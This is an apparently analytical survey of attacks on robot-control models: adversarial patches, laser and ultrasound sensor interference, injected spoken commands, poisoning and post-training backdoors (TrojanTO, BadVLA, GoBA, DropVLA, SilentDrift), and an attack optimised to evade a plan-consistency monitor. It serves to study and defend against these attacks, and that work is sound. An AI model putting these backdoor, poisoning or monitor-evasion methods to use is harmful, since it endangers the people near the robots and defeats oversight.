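The older patches were even less effective when the attacker lacked images from the test environment. Fu and colleagues computed a second set of patches from photographs of real robots, using the original OpenVLA, and tested them in simulation. The Spatial checkpoint's failure rate under UADA fell from 100% to 29.4%, close to the 26.8% for random noise. VLA-Hijack still caused an average failure rate of 63.68% across all twelve policies.

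*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) also optimises a single patch on image features. The patch draws the model's attention from the instruction to itself and weakens the match between image and text. In experiments, including physical trials, the attack transferred consistently across models, tasks and viewpoints. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) considers an attacker with only limited observations, which is closer to the position of someone outside the robot's control system.

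### Printed patches on a real arm

In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the same attacks on three policies in simulation. TMA made OpenVLA fail in 100% of attempts, SpatialVLA in 54.65%, and π0-fast, a version of π0 that uses the FAST tokeniser, in 24.75%. They then printed a TMA patch and placed it in front of a real Franka arm controlled by π0-fast. The attack succeeded in 42.5% of 200 trials.

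Both figures for π0-fast count every failed task as a success for the attacker. In a study of sensor attacks described below, a different π0-fast checkpoint failed 14.5% of its LIBERO attempts without any attack, so the patch may have raised the failure rate by only about ten percentage points in simulation. On the real arm, a backdoored version of the policy succeeded in only 60% of attempts without the trigger. If the clean policy was similarly unreliable, the printed patch may have had almost no effect. Testing a random printed patch in the same position would have shown whether this was the case.

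Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute OpenVLA's weakness to its simple action bins, but the three policies also differ in other ways. π0-fast was vulnerable to FreezeVLA, an attack that searches for images that make the arm stop responding. The attack kept the arm still in 59.80% of trials.

### Attacks through the instruction

Words are discrete, so an attacker cannot change them by tiny amounts the way they can change pixels. RoboGCG adapts a language-model attack that uses gradients to find candidate replacement tokens and keeps those that bring the output closest to the attacker's goal. The resulting text often looks like nonsense to people.

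In Li, Zhao and colleagues' tests, RoboGCG left the arm motionless in 79.05% of trials with OpenVLA, 6.92% with SpatialVLA and none with π0-fast. These figures don't measure other kinds of failure, such as the arm moving but doing the wrong thing.

Ordinary wording can be just as harmful. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues added a spoken command telling the robot to ignore its instruction and stay still. OpenVLA-OFT's average success rate in simulation fell from 97.1% to 1.8%, while π0-fast's stayed at 85.5%. Lu and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA-OFT is vulnerable because of its extra module for following instructions.

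A simpler possible explanation is that any unfamiliar addition would have had the same effect. In LIBERO-MOR, one irrelevant clause reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success to almost zero. Lu and colleagues did not test a harmless sentence of the same length, which would be the equivalent of a random patch.

### Interference with cameras and microphones

Lu and colleagues' study covers six attacks on cameras and two on microphones. Lasers can overexpose the camera's sensor or add coloured stripes to the image, and a projector can cast false patterns into the scene. Electromagnetic interference during transmission adds coloured stripes to the image or misplaces a section of it. Ultrasound can disturb the camera's stabilisation and blur the image. Ultrasound can also drown out a spoken command or insert a false one without audible sound.

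The attacker has only black-box access and does not compute gradients. Lu and colleagues simulated the effects on LIBERO, then attacked a real Franka arm that had to pick up and place a block. The table shows average success in simulation at the strongest camera settings and the number of successes in ten trials on the arm.

| Interference | OpenVLA-OFT, simulated | OpenVLA-OFT, real | π0, simulated | π0, real |
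|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 8 | 94.2% | 10 |
| Laser overexposure | 47.6% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| Projected light | 93.3% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| Electromagnetic stripes | 96.1% | 0 | 93.2% | 6 |
| Electromagnetic misplacement | 66.4% | 0 | 76.2% | 0 |
| Laser stripes | 83.0% | 0 | 76.1% | 3 |
| Ultrasound blur | 44.6% | 0 | 61.4% | 1 |
| Command drowned out | 62.5% | 7 | 18.5% | 0 |
| False command added | 1.8% | 0 | 78.3% | 9 |

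The real and simulated results were broadly similar for the microphone attacks but not for all the camera attacks, although Lu and colleagues describe them as strongly aligned. Projected light barely affected either policy in simulation but stopped both almost completely on the real arm. The real interference may have been stronger than the simulated interference. The real policies may also have had less margin for error, because the team had fine-tuned them on only one hour of demonstrations.

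Simulation can overestimate or underestimate an attack's effect. It can overestimate a printed patch, which has to work despite changes in angle and lighting that a digital patch avoids, and underestimate a real laser, which can damage the image in ways that the simulator leaves out.

Random noise is a less useful comparison for these attacks because the attacker does not optimise a pattern for the policy. The camera attacks resemble severe versions of ordinary blur and occlusion, except that an attacker can trigger them at the worst moment. With the command drowned out, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 97.6% of attempts on the Object suite, consistent with Fei and colleagues' test of that suite without instructions. On the Goal suite, where the same scene can have different goals, it succeeded in only 10.2%.

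Lu and colleagues repaired some of the weaknesses by training the policies further on attacked images. For OpenVLA on the Object suite, this raised success under medium blur from 0% to 66.6%. The training produces a new checkpoint, which needs its own tests.

### Small changes across the whole image

In *How vulnerable is my policy?*, Patil, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tested five imitation policies in simulation, including Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT, a transformer that predicts actions from a learned set of discrete codes. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 on Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The random noise has a standard deviation equal to the attack's limit on pixel changes, so it is at least comparable in size to the attack.

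| Change to the image | Diffusion Policy | VQ-BeT | Plain behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Random noise | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Universal perturbation from another policy | 0.61–0.80 | 0.17–0.31 | 0.14–0.27 |
| Universal perturbation from the same policy | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Noise accounts for 0.06 of Diffusion Policy's drop of 0.74 and 0.07 of VQ-BeT's drop of 0.54. The perturbations transferred well to VQ-BeT even though the attacker computed them on policies with different training objectives. The policies share an image-encoder design, ResNet-18, which may have helped the perturbations transfer. Switching to the larger ResNet-50 weakened the attacks but did not eliminate their effect.

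How well a perturbation transfers between policies also depends on the task. On Lift, where the robot only has to raise a cube, perturbations computed on other policies did not reduce Diffusion Policy's perfect score, and VQ-BeT still scored at least 0.94. Perturbations computed on each policy itself reduced both scores to zero. Patil and colleagues suggest that harder tasks leave less room for error, so even a poorly matched perturbation can cause failure.

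They also found that Diffusion Policy resisted universal perturbations better when it executed more actions before processing a new image. This may be because the policy processes fewer altered images in each attempt.

VLA designs differ greatly in how much of an attack's damage random noise can explain. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) compared a white-box attack limited to 8/255 with random noise whose typical value was about six times that limit. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 96.5% to 89.0% with noise and to 18.2% under attack. DeepThinkVLA, which writes out a plan before acting, fell from 93.0% to 92.7% with noise and to 49.8% under attack.

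RD-VLA, which refines an internal representation in a loop, had a success rate of 89.2% on clean images, but only 14.8% with noise and 0% under attack. Noise tests would reveal most of this policy's weakness without a search for inputs that make it fail, but they would miss most of the weakness in the other two policies.

### When the training log contains weak opponents

A Decision Transformer can fail against an opponent, such as another player or a disturbance that pushes the robot, even when nobody alters its sensor readings. This happens because the return-to-go records how well an attempt ended but not whether the policy's own action or the opponent's mistake was responsible.

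*Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (Tang, Marques and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small game. The player chooses action 0 or action 1, and the opponent replies after seeing the choice. The best possible return is 6. Against the strongest reply, action 0 earns 0 and action 1 earns 1, so a cautious player should always choose action 1.

The training log comes from two players who act at random. For each action, it contains high-return attempts in which the opponent replied badly. When the operator asks for a return of 6, the Decision Transformer imitates those attempts and treats both actions as good. If it chose each action half the time, a strong opponent would hold it to an average return of 0.5. Training on average returns doesn't solve the problem, because action 0 has the higher average against a random opponent.

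Lowering the target return sometimes improves the worst-case return. In this game, a target of about 1 produced a worst-case return of 1. In a second game, three actions had worst-case returns of −15, −6 and 1, and the Decision Transformer still split its choices between the last two when given a target of 1. Lowering the target is therefore not a reliable fix, but a tester with a frozen checkpoint can try several targets against strong opponents.

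Tang and colleagues' remedy changes the labels in the training log. It replaces each recorded return with the value of an action against the strongest reply found in the data:

Q(s, a) = min over ā of [ r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here ā is the opponent's reply, r the immediate reward, and a′ the player's next action in the new state s′. The formula assumes that the opponent chooses the reply that is worst for the player, who then chooses the best next action. A new Decision Transformer must be trained on the relabelled log, so the remedy requires the original data and cannot repair a checkpoint whose weights stay frozen.

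In Connect Four, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the ordinary Decision Transformer averaged −0.57 against an opponent that made the best move 70% of the time. The retrained version averaged 0.02. Both lost every game to a perfect opponent. On simulated walkers and runners with disturbed movements, retraining usually improved the worst-case return, but some differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

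The formula also has a weakness when chance affects the next state. Tang, Cheng and Kumar (2025) give an example in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling*, where a safe action always earns 8. After the risky action, the opponent's best reply leads to a state worth 5 with 90% probability and 15 with 10% probability, so the risky action is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6. The earlier method can overvalue it because it treats the 15 as an outcome the player could choose.

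The successor method, CART, averages returns over random outcomes before taking the minimum over the opponent's actions, so it selects the safe action. It had the best average worst-case return across five small artificial games, but it requires retraining, and the experiments did not include robots.

### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that at least one harmful input exists under the test conditions, but when an attack fails, harmful inputs may still exist that the search did not find. Trinh and colleagues' results for OpenVLA-OFT show that a weak attack can make a vulnerable policy look nearly immune. The policy's success rate was 95.5% under a black-box attack with 100 queries, 83.5% under an attack with a single gradient step, and 18.2% under one with ten gradient steps.

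Patil and colleagues' results contain a similar case. Diffusion Policy's success rate on Lift was 25% under their per-frame attack and 0% under their universal perturbation. If both attacks had the same pixel limit, the per-frame search must have missed a stronger attack, because applying the universal perturbation to every frame was one of the possible solutions.

The definition of success can also make an attack look weak. In *AttackVLA*, a standard gradient attack on images succeeded in only 17.00% of trials with OpenVLA, but an attack counted as successful only if the arm stayed still. The robot may also have failed its task in many of the other 83% of trials.

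Defences need to be tested against attackers who know about them. Trinh and colleagues built a monitor that checks whether DeepThinkVLA's actions match its written plan. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection, the monitor scored 0.996 against a simple corruption of the plan. When they optimised the attack to evade the monitor as well, the score fell to 0.493.

Randomised smoothing, which averages a policy's actions over several noisy copies of the image, raised Diffusion Policy's success under attack from 25% to 98% on Lift but only from 23% to 24% on Push-T. Patil and colleagues suspect that it fails on Push-T because averaging two good movements can produce a bad one. The Lift result applies only to the attack they ran. Showing that no change to the image within a given pixel limit can make the policy fail would require a mathematical proof.

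## Can a backdoor be added to a trajectory model after training?

Most backdoor attacks on reinforcement-learning agents have interfered with the data or the training run. TrojanTO (Dai et al., ICLR 2026) instead fine-tunes a finished checkpoint of a Decision Transformer or a related model on ten trajectories. Across six simulated tasks, the altered policies produced the attacker's chosen action in 71.9% of triggered attempts on average and kept 91.4% of their normal return without the trigger. The attack is therefore possible on small models, but its success varies greatly with the task and the chosen action.

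### Before, during and after training

Dai and colleagues classify backdoor attacks by when the attacker intervenes. Before training, an attacker can poison a dataset that someone else will use. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) did this for offline reinforcement learning in *BAFFLE*. They first trained an agent to earn as little reward as possible, to find the most damaging actions. They then replaced 10% of the dataset with records that combine the trigger, one of these actions and a high reward.

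Policies trained on the poisoned logs with nine different algorithms lost only 3.4% of their return on average when the trigger was absent. When it was present for 20 steps in a row, returns fell by 47.4% to 64.7%, depending on the task. The fall was smaller, at 49.5%, for CQL, an algorithm that assigns low values to actions missing from the data. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) have since designed an attack against this kind of algorithm in *CS-GBA*.

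In a training-time attack, the attacker interferes with the training run, usually by changing rewards. *TrojanWorld* (2026) describes two examples. TrojDRL combines a small amount of poisoned data with modified rewards, and SleeperNets adjusts its false rewards as training proceeds so that the agent learns a prescribed action.

| When the attacker acts | What the attacker controls | Example | Main obstacle for the attacker |
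|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Part of the dataset | Baffle | A small share of bad data has to survive training that someone else controls |
| During training | The training run, often the rewards | SleeperNets | Requires privileged access |
| After training | The weights of a checkpoint | TrojanTO | The user has to install the altered checkpoint, and may fine-tune it |

A backdoor can also become active long after the attacker plants it. *UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker contributes two sets of trajectories with the same trigger, one with bad actions and one with good actions. The sets offset each other during training, so the trigger has little effect. Later the attacker asks the data provider to delete the good set, as privacy rules may allow, and the backdoor becomes active. In one setting the trigger already lowered the return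 by 26.0% before the deletion, so the concealment was imperfect. Wang and colleagues point out that TrojanTO's trigger works from the start, so an audit could find it before deployment, although the detection methods that Dai and colleagues tried did not find it reliably.

### Why false rewards add little

False rewards work on value-based agents because they raise the estimated value of a bad action whenever the trigger appears. A Decision Transformer learns to copy the recorded actions instead of estimating their value, so false rewards should matter much less.

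Dai and colleagues attached different false rewards to the target action while planting a backdoor. In three types of model on two tasks, the attack success rate (ASR) and benign task performance (BTP) followed similar curves whatever the reward.

Gong and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. One of the nine algorithms they tested was plain behaviour cloning, which ignores rewards. Its return still fell by 59.9% under the trigger, within the range of 44.0% to 65.3% for the other eight. False rewards cannot have caused that fall, and the triggers had only minor effects on clean policies, so the replaced actions must have. Baffle should therefore not fail on Decision Transformers merely because it manipulates rewards.

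The reward test also supports a narrower conclusion than the one Dai and colleagues draw. They used a single target action, one of the easiest to plant, and kept the poisoned actions in the data throughout. The test shows that false rewards add little once an attacker has replaced the actions, but not that Decision Transformers are safe from reward tampering in general. For example, the Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer changes only the return labels in the training log, and the retrained policy chooses different actions.

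Robustness to accidental errors in the training data gives little protection against a backdoor. In *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) added random noise to 30% of the recorded steps, and the Decision Transformer held up better than most other algorithms, especially when data were scarce. But random errors differ from one step to the next and partly cancel out, whereas a backdoor pairs the same signal with the same action every time.

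### How TrojanTO alters a checkpoint

The attacker wants a policy that outputs the target action when the trigger is present and otherwise behaves like the clean one. Dai and colleagues write this as a sum of two distances, added up over many states:

minimise ‖π̃(h, s + δ) − a†‖ + λ · ‖π̃(h, s) − π(h, s)‖

Here π is the clean policy, π̃ the altered one, s the current state reading, and h the rest of the input, including earlier steps and the return-to-go. The trigger is δ, the target action is a†, and λ weights the second distance. If the target is (1, 1, 1) and the altered policy outputs (0.9, 1.0, 0.8) under the trigger, the first distance is √(0.1² + 0² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22. If the two policies' outputs without the trigger differ only by 0.1 in one component, the second distance is 0.1.

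The training loss replaces the second distance with a simpler one. It compares the altered policy's output with the actions recorded in the attacker's trajectories instead of the clean policy's output. If those trajectories are poor, the altered policy learns poor behaviour, which a user may notice. Trajectory filtering is meant to prevent this by discarding short attempts, assuming that long ones are successful. That assumption is reasonable for a walking robot whose attempt ends when it falls.

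In batch poisoning, TrojanTO trains on two copies of each batch, one unchanged and one with the trigger at a single random step. It uses a single step because, at run time, the trigger first appears at the end of an otherwise normal history. If every step of a training sequence contained the trigger, the network would learn to respond to a history that does not occur at run time.

In alternating training, the attacker adjusts the trigger and the weights in turn. The attacker holds the weights fixed and uses gradients to find the trigger that brings the output closest to the target, then holds the trigger fixed and trains the policy to respond to it more strongly. Dai and colleagues took the idea from IMC, a method in *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) that alternates between changing an input and changing a classifier.

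They then removed one component at a time and averaged the results over all models and tasks:

| Version | ASR | BTP |
|---|---|---|
| Full TrojanTO | 0.719 | 0.914 |
| Without trajectory filtering | 0.678 | 0.850 |
| Without batch poisoning | 0.528 | 0.836 |
| Without alternating training | 0.507 | 0.911 |

Batch poisoning and alternating training account for most of the attack's success, while filtering mainly protects normal performance. But alternating too often makes the attack less successful. On the three walking and running tasks, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.59 without alternation, 0.80 at a moderate frequency, and 0.53 at the highest frequency.

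The value of filtering for the longest attempts depends on whether length indicates a good attempt. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the log contains 1,000 attempts of 1,000 steps each, so length cannot separate good attempts from bad ones. Selecting the shortest attempts instead of the longest made almost no difference there. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot crosses a maze, a long attempt may be one in which the robot was slow or lost. Removing the filter there raised the Decision Transformer's ASR from 0.296 to 0.657, although BTP fell from 0.843 to 0.768. ASR also rose for the other two model types.

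Success also depends on which sensor readings carry the trigger. On HalfCheetah, the attack success rate for one target action ranged from 0.000 to 0.915 across different sets of three readings, and it was 0.000 when every reading was altered. In another comparison, only a learned trigger worked on HalfCheetah, but on Walker2d a hand-designed trigger had a higher success rate than the learned one (0.617 against 0.367).

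Dai and colleagues found no rule for choosing which readings to put the trigger in. The readings with the most influence on the policy's output, as measured by gradients, worked no better than random ones. Their later experiments used the most successful set they had tried, so the averages apply to an attacker who has already found a good place for the trigger.

### Results on six tasks

In the main experiment, Dai and colleagues attacked three types of model: the Decision Transformer; the Graph Decision Transformer, which represents the links between states, actions and returns as a graph; and the Decision ConvFormer, which replaces the transformer's attention with filters over neighbouring steps. The tasks come from D4RL, a public collection of logs for offline reinforcement learning. They involve walking or running (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d), navigation (AntMaze), operating household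 objects with a robot arm (Kitchen) and turning a pen with a robot hand (Pen). For each pairing of model and task, the team used three training runs and three target actions.

TrojanTO averaged an ASR of 0.719 and a BTP of 0.914, compared with 0.369 and 0.792 for Baffle and 0.575 and 0.853 for IMC. The table shows TrojanTO's results by task, averaged over the target actions.

| Task | Decision Transformer, ASR | Decision Transformer, BTP | Graph Decision Transformer, ASR | Decision ConvFormer, ASR |
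|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.362 | 0.882 | 0.508 | 0.931 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.967 | 1.000 |
| Walker2d | 0.990 | 0.926 | 0.418 | 0.995 |
| AntMaze | 0.296 | 0.843 | 0.334 | 0.572 |
| Kitchen | 0.969 | 0.455 | 0.889 | 0.960 |
| Pen | 0.661 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.428 |

On Kitchen, the altered Decision Transformer lost more than half its normal return even without the trigger, so a user who tested it would probably notice. Baffle did less damage there, with a BTP of 0.662 and nearly the same ASR. IMC had a higher ASR than TrojanTO on AntMaze and Pen with the Decision ConvFormer.

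Dai and colleagues also report a combined score, the harmonic mean of the two measures:

CP = 2 × ASR × BTP / (ASR + BTP)

For the Decision Transformer on HalfCheetah, this gives 2 × 1.000 × 0.982 / 1.982 = 0.991. On Hopper, the averages in the table would give 0.513, but the reported score is 0.365 because it is the average of the scores for each run. A run in which the attack almost never works scores close to zero, however well the policy performs otherwise. Over all models and tasks, TrojanTO's combined score was 0.701, compared with 0.551 for IMC and 0.342 for Baffle.

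The ten trajectories are about 0.3% of the average dataset of 3,318 trajectories, ranging from 0.1% on AntMaze to 1.7% on Kitchen. Comparing this share with Baffle's 10% is a poor way to judge which attack is easier to carry out, because a Baffle attacker only needs to be able to contribute data, while a TrojanTO attacker needs to be able to replace the policy's weights.

### Target actions inside the range

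The Decision Transformer's 0.362 on Hopper is the average of attack success rates (ASRs) of 1.000, 0.020 and 0.067 for three target actions. The attack always worked when every component of the target was at its maximum and almost never worked for the other two targets. The other attacks show the same pattern when averaged over all models and tasks. The last row of this table is calculated from the overall averages and the other two rows.

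| Target action | Baffle, ASR | IMC, ASR | TrojanTO, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every component at its maximum | 0.862 | 0.837 | 0.979 |
| Components rise in equal steps | 0.112 | 0.355 | 0.550 |
| Fixed random values | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

This is probably because a policy's output is confined to a fixed range. To reach the maximum, the attacker only has to push the output high enough, and pushing it too far makes no difference. To reach a target inside the range, the attacker has to bring every component of the output to the right value at once. If each component independently fell within the tolerance 95% of the time, all three components on Hopper would be within it 86% of the time, but all 24 on Pen would be within it only 29% of the time.

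However, the number of components does not explain the differences between tasks. The Decision Transformer was much harder to attack on Hopper, which has three components, than on Kitchen, which has nine. Even with 1,000 trajectories instead of ten, ASR on Hopper was still only 0.32 for the target that rises in steps, averaged over the Decision Transformer and the Decision ConvFormer.

On Pen, all three attacks scored 0.000 for that target on every model, possibly because no attack could produce the target action. If its components continue to rise at the published spacing, the twelfth and all later ones exceed the maximum.

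Dai and colleagues say that earlier studies often tested only target actions at the boundary of the action range. Baffle would look fairly effective if tested only on those, and TrojanTO's clearest advantage is on targets inside the range. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to both baselines, Baffle and IMC. Gong and colleagues designed Baffle to lower a policy's return by any means, so Dai and colleagues had to replace its damaging actions with a fixed target action. IMC was designed for classifiers.

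The baseline figures are also inconsistent. For the Decision Transformer on Hopper with the boundary target, one table lists Baffle's ASR as 0.986 and its BTP as 0.623, while another has the two numbers swapped. The same swap occurs on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Baffle and IMC also have identical results, to three decimals, for the Decision ConvFormer on three tasks. If the swapped columns are in the main results, Baffle's overall ASR would be about 0.33 instead of 0.369. TrojanTO would still lead, but the exact margins are unreliable.

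### From one action to a failed task

ASR covers only the triggered step, so Dai and colleagues measured the effect on the whole task by repeating the trigger. Without the trigger, their altered policy earned 86.6% of the clean policy's return. It earned 76.6% when the trigger was present for five steps in a row and 1.8% when it was present for ten.

A short attack may therefore do little damage, while a slightly longer one can ruin the attempt. For the five-step trigger, Baffle was more harmful and reduced its policy's return from 75.1% to 51.4%. The damage from isolated triggers can also accumulate. TrojanTO's policy had a return of 39.8% when the trigger appeared at one step in every 50.

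In another version of the attack, a single trigger makes the policy repeat the target action for several steps. When the attack aimed for 15 further steps, the combined score was still between 0.880 and 0.973 on the three walking and running tasks, but only for the boundary target. The effect cannot last much longer because the triggered reading eventually drops out of the Decision Transformer's input.

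These experiments measure lost simulated reward, not physical harm. A low return on Hopper could mean that the robot fell or that it stood still. The same wrong action could be disastrous near a person but harmless in an empty room, and no TrojanTO experiment compared such situations.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker has to change the policy's state readings while the robot is running. In the walking tasks, these include the positions and speeds of body parts, which an outsider cannot alter by placing an object in front of a camera. The attacker would need access to the sensors or to the software that passes on their readings. The trigger doesn't have to be exact. When Dai and colleagues randomly changed each of its components by up to 10%, ASR for the boundary target fell from 0.980 to 0.777 on Walker2d and stayed at 1.000 on HalfCheetah.

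Someone with that much access could also attack a clean policy with adversarial readings. The advantage of a backdoor is that a prepared signal produces a chosen action without any computation at run time. A tester could measure how much the altered weights contribute by applying the same trigger to the clean policy. Gong and colleagues ran this control for Baffle, but the TrojanTO tables contain no equivalent. The control matters more for TrojanTO because the attacker optimises the trigger with gradients, much like an adversarial input.

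Dai and colleagues did not test image inputs, which they name as a next step. Gong and colleagues used images in a driving task, where a patch covering less than 1% of the view lowered returns by 47.4% on average. This shows that a visual trigger can work on a learned controller, but none of the nine algorithms they tested was a Decision Transformer, and they planted the backdoor through the training data.

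The experiments also gave the attacker better data than the stated scenario allows. In that scenario, the attacker cannot access the original dataset and collects ten trajectories by running the policy or another agent. Running it would look like a routine test. In the experiments, the ten trajectories came from the original dataset. Trajectories from another source might work as well, but the results don't show this.

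### The argument from training cost

Dai and colleagues justify attacking finished checkpoints partly on the grounds that repeating the training becomes impractical for an attacker as policies grow, while altering a published checkpoint still takes few resources. They did not test this argument on a large model.

The Decision Transformers they attacked have three layers and a width of 128 or 256, which gives about 0.6 to 2.4 million weights in the transformer layers by the usual estimate of 12 × layers × width². The team trained all its models on desktop graphics cards, the RTX 3090 and 4090. They trained 54 clean policies before attacking any of them, covering three model types and six tasks with three runs each. An attacker could retrain policies this small from scratch, so the experiments show that retraining is unnecessary, but not that it would take too much computing power.

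The published results do not compare how long the attack takes with how long full training takes. They also do not show whether ten trajectories would be enough to alter a policy with billions of weights without harming its normal performance. TrojanTO fine-tunes the model with gradients, which takes more computation as the number of weights grows. Dai and colleagues suggest that editing a few weights directly might avoid fine-tuning. Other researchers have used this method to plant backdoors in language models within seconds, but Dai and colleagues have not tried it on a robot policy.

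## What can backdoors make vision-language-action policies do?

Backdoors in VLA policies differ mainly in how precisely the trigger controls the robot. *TMT* (2026), a study of backdoor detection, illustrates three attacks on one LIBERO task, in which the robot must put a can of alphabet soup and a can of tomato sauce in a basket. With BadVLA, the arm moves away from both cans. With GoBA, it picks up a different object and carries it off. With DropVLA, it approaches a can as usual, but then the gripper opens. A fourth attack, SilentDrift, gradually shifts the hand's path until it misses the object.

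All four attacks insert the backdoor during the fine-tuning of a pretrained model, so the attacker does not have to train a large policy from scratch. BadVLA requires control of the fine-tuning run, while the other three only require adding some altered demonstrations to the training data.

### Making the task fail

Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *BadVLA*, assume that a customer pays someone else to fine-tune a policy and that this supplier is the attacker. The attack has two stages. In the first, the attacker trains the part of the model that turns images into feature vectors, using this objective:

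minimise the average of ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖² − α · ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

Here f₀ is a frozen copy of the original model, f is the altered model, x is a clean input and x′ is the same input with the trigger. The first term keeps the features of clean inputs close to their original values. The second term has a minus sign, so training pushes the features of triggered inputs away from those of clean inputs, and α sets how strongly it does so. The cosine similarity between clean and triggered features, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, fell from 0.98 to 0.21.

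In the second stage, the attacker freezes the altered part and trains the rest of the model on clean demonstrations. The rest never learns to handle the displaced features, so the robot moves incorrectly when the trigger appears. The training data contain no harmful actions, and the attacker does not choose what the robot will do.

When the trigger was a block of pixels, the altered OpenVLA policies completed 95.0% to 96.7% of tasks in each LIBERO suite without the trigger and none with it. Clean policies kept their usual success rates when the same block was in view, so the altered weights must be responsible for the failures. The TrojanTO results lack this control. Most of the rates in *BadVLA* are multiples of 1/60, which suggests about 60 attempts per suite, so the difference between 95.0% and 96.7% may be a single attempt.

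Zhou, Tie and colleagues calculate the attack success rate (ASR) by multiplying the share of success a policy loses when the trigger is present by the share it keeps when the trigger is absent. On the Long suite, the backdoored policy always failed with the trigger and succeeded 95.0% of the time without it, compared with 96.7% for the policy without a backdoor, giving an ASR of 98.2%. A policy that fails with or without the trigger has an ASR of zero under this formula, but would have an ASR of 100% if the measure were simply the failure rate under the trigger.

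One study also tried ordinary data poisoning, pairing the trigger with random actions. The resulting policies failed every task, even without the trigger. Later attacks paired the trigger with consistent actions and preserved normal performance, so data poisoning does not fail on VLA models in general.

### Pursuing another goal

Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) describe one of these later attacks, GoBA, in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*. The attacker adds demonstrations to a dataset that others will use, and needs no knowledge of the model. In the main experiment, the trigger was a box with a toxic-material label. Human operators recorded demonstrations in which the simulated arm picked up the box and put it on the right side of the table instead of following its instruction.

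Training on the mixed data with the ordinary imitation objective also trains the backdoor, because copying the box demonstrations reduces the same loss as copying the others. The malicious demonstrations made up 10% of the data, or five or six per task alongside 50 clean ones.

Zhou, Xiao and colleagues recorded how far the robot got with the attacker's task. The table gives averages over the four LIBERO suites.

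| Result | π0 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Clean tasks completed, no box in view | 94.9% | 79.6% |
| Original task failed, box in view | 100.0% | 98.9% |
| Robot touched nothing | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Robot tried to move the box but did not finish | 3.0% | 37.2% |
| Robot put the box where the attacker wanted it | 97.0% | 58.4% |

OpenVLA often failed at the attacker's task as well as the original one. Had the study counted only failed tasks, the attack would have looked almost equally successful on both policies. Objects that were hard to grasp also led to more unfinished attempts, so a policy's skill limits what a backdoor can make it do. The trigger's colour had a large effect on the attack's success, while its size had little effect.

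Poisoned demonstrations work on π0, a flow-matching policy, because they do not depend on how the policy represents actions. In *FlowHijack*, which attacks the process that flow-matching policies use to generate movements, An, Luo and colleagues argue that backdoors designed for policies with discrete action tokens cannot be applied directly to flow-matching policies. That may be true of attacks that manipulate token probabilities, but not of poisoned demonstrations.

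### Opening the gripper at a chosen moment

*DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), an attack first published as TabVLA, leaves the task and most of the movement unchanged. In a few fine-tuning demonstrations, the attacker adds a visual mark while the gripper is holding an object and changes the recorded gripper command from "closed" to "open" for several consecutive steps. Changing isolated steps could give the policy conflicting examples, because training divides each demonstration into overlapping chunks.

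In the smallest test, the attacker altered 0.31% of the 432 demonstrations for the Spatial suite, or about one. The trigger could be tested only in attempts where the robot had lifted the object, and in 98.67% of those the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds of the trigger. Without the trigger, the policy succeeded 99.17% as often as the clean policy. Both figures are averages over three training runs.

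The backdoor also worked on tasks that the attacker had not poisoned. A policy fine-tuned on the Spatial suite opened its gripper in 96.27% of valid attempts on the Goal suite.

Changing the mark's shape or size made no difference, but changing its position in the image did. When Xu, Li and colleagues moved the mark to the centre of the image, the attack success rate for the policy trained with a visual trigger fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. A tester who showed this policy the correct trigger in a different position could therefore miss the backdoor.

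A word added to the instruction triggered the backdoor less reliably when few demonstrations were poisoned. The attack success rate was 100% with 5% of the demonstrations poisoned, but it averaged 31.17% with 0.31% poisoned and varied widely between training runs.

### Drifting off course

Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SilentDrift*, exploit the fact that many VLA policies output displacements and execute them in chunks. If the attacker adds an error δ to each displacement, the errors add up by the end of a chunk of K steps:

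position error = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K

An error of one millimetre per step adds up to five centimetres after 50 steps, and the policy cannot correct it before processing the next image.

The attacker poisons one demonstration per task, about 2% of the data, and needs no access to the model. In each poisoned demonstration, the attacker alters the part where the hand approaches the object, so that the trigger is in view and the recorded movements have a growing offset. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of clean success that the policy loses when the trigger is present.

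| Policy | Success before the attack | Success with the backdoor, no trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% | 93.2% |
| π0 | 93.2% | 92.4% | 92.7% |

These averages imply that both policies still completed roughly 6% to 7% of tasks with the trigger present. All the results come from simulation.

The attack success rate rose substantially when the policy executed four steps per prediction instead of one, which supports the chunking explanation. But chunking is probably not the only cause. The policy has learned to add the offset when it sees the trigger, so a new image may produce another offset instead of a correction. An attacker could also train a policy that outputs absolute positions, such as X-VLA, to aim for the wrong place.

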